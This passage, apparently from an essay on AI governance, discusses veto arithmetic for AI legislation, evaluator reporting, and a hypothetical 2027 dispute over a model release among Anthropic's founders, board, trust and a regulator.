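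President Trump opposes binding rules and could veto them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counted at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would need up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans even if every Democrat agreed. Wiblin thought whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress might attract enough support.

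Until a law passes, Anthropic could sign contracts requiring evaluators to send each report to managers, the full board and the trustees at the same time. A regulator could also receive the reports later. This would do very little harm to the mission, unless officials used the reports to demand military access or to favour a competitor.

### A disputed release

Suppose five of Anthropic's seven founders want to release a model in early 2027. Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, the members of the board's safety committee, think criminals could use it to attack hospitals, and Reed Hastings agrees. The three directors elected by shareholders support the release, and the trust's fourth seat is empty, as it was in October. Assume the committee has no veto of its own.

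Under the present rules, the committee asks the full board to stop the release. The board splits three to three, so the motion fails and management can go ahead. The founders do not need their 50.1% because shareholders do not vote on releases. A shareholder's lawsuit would probably fail if the directors had read the evidence and discussed it.

The trustees could try to elect a fourth director, though they might have to wait for the nominating committee's consent. If the new director sided with the safety committee, the board could stop the release by four votes to three. The founders could then ask employees to help them overrule the trust.

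Such a dispute could escalate. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the trust's design, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic too.

If seats had to be filled within 60 days, the fourth director would already be on the board, and the release would stop only if that director agreed with the safety committee. The trust would have all its directors when it needed them, but the founders could still turn to the employees.

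Outside evaluators and a regulator would change the dispute more. The evaluators would send their findings to the board, the trustees and the regulator before the release. If the regulator found the risk unacceptable and had the power Amodei proposed, it could block the model even if the board was split. Employees can help the founders overrule the trust but not a regulator. Anthropic could contest the order, though the model would stay off the market in the meantime only if the law required it.

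The regulator could also approve the model by mistake or because officials feared falling behind China. The safety committee would then have to rely on the board again. If the regulator's power covered only public releases, Anthropic could keep using a blocked model internally to help build a more capable one.
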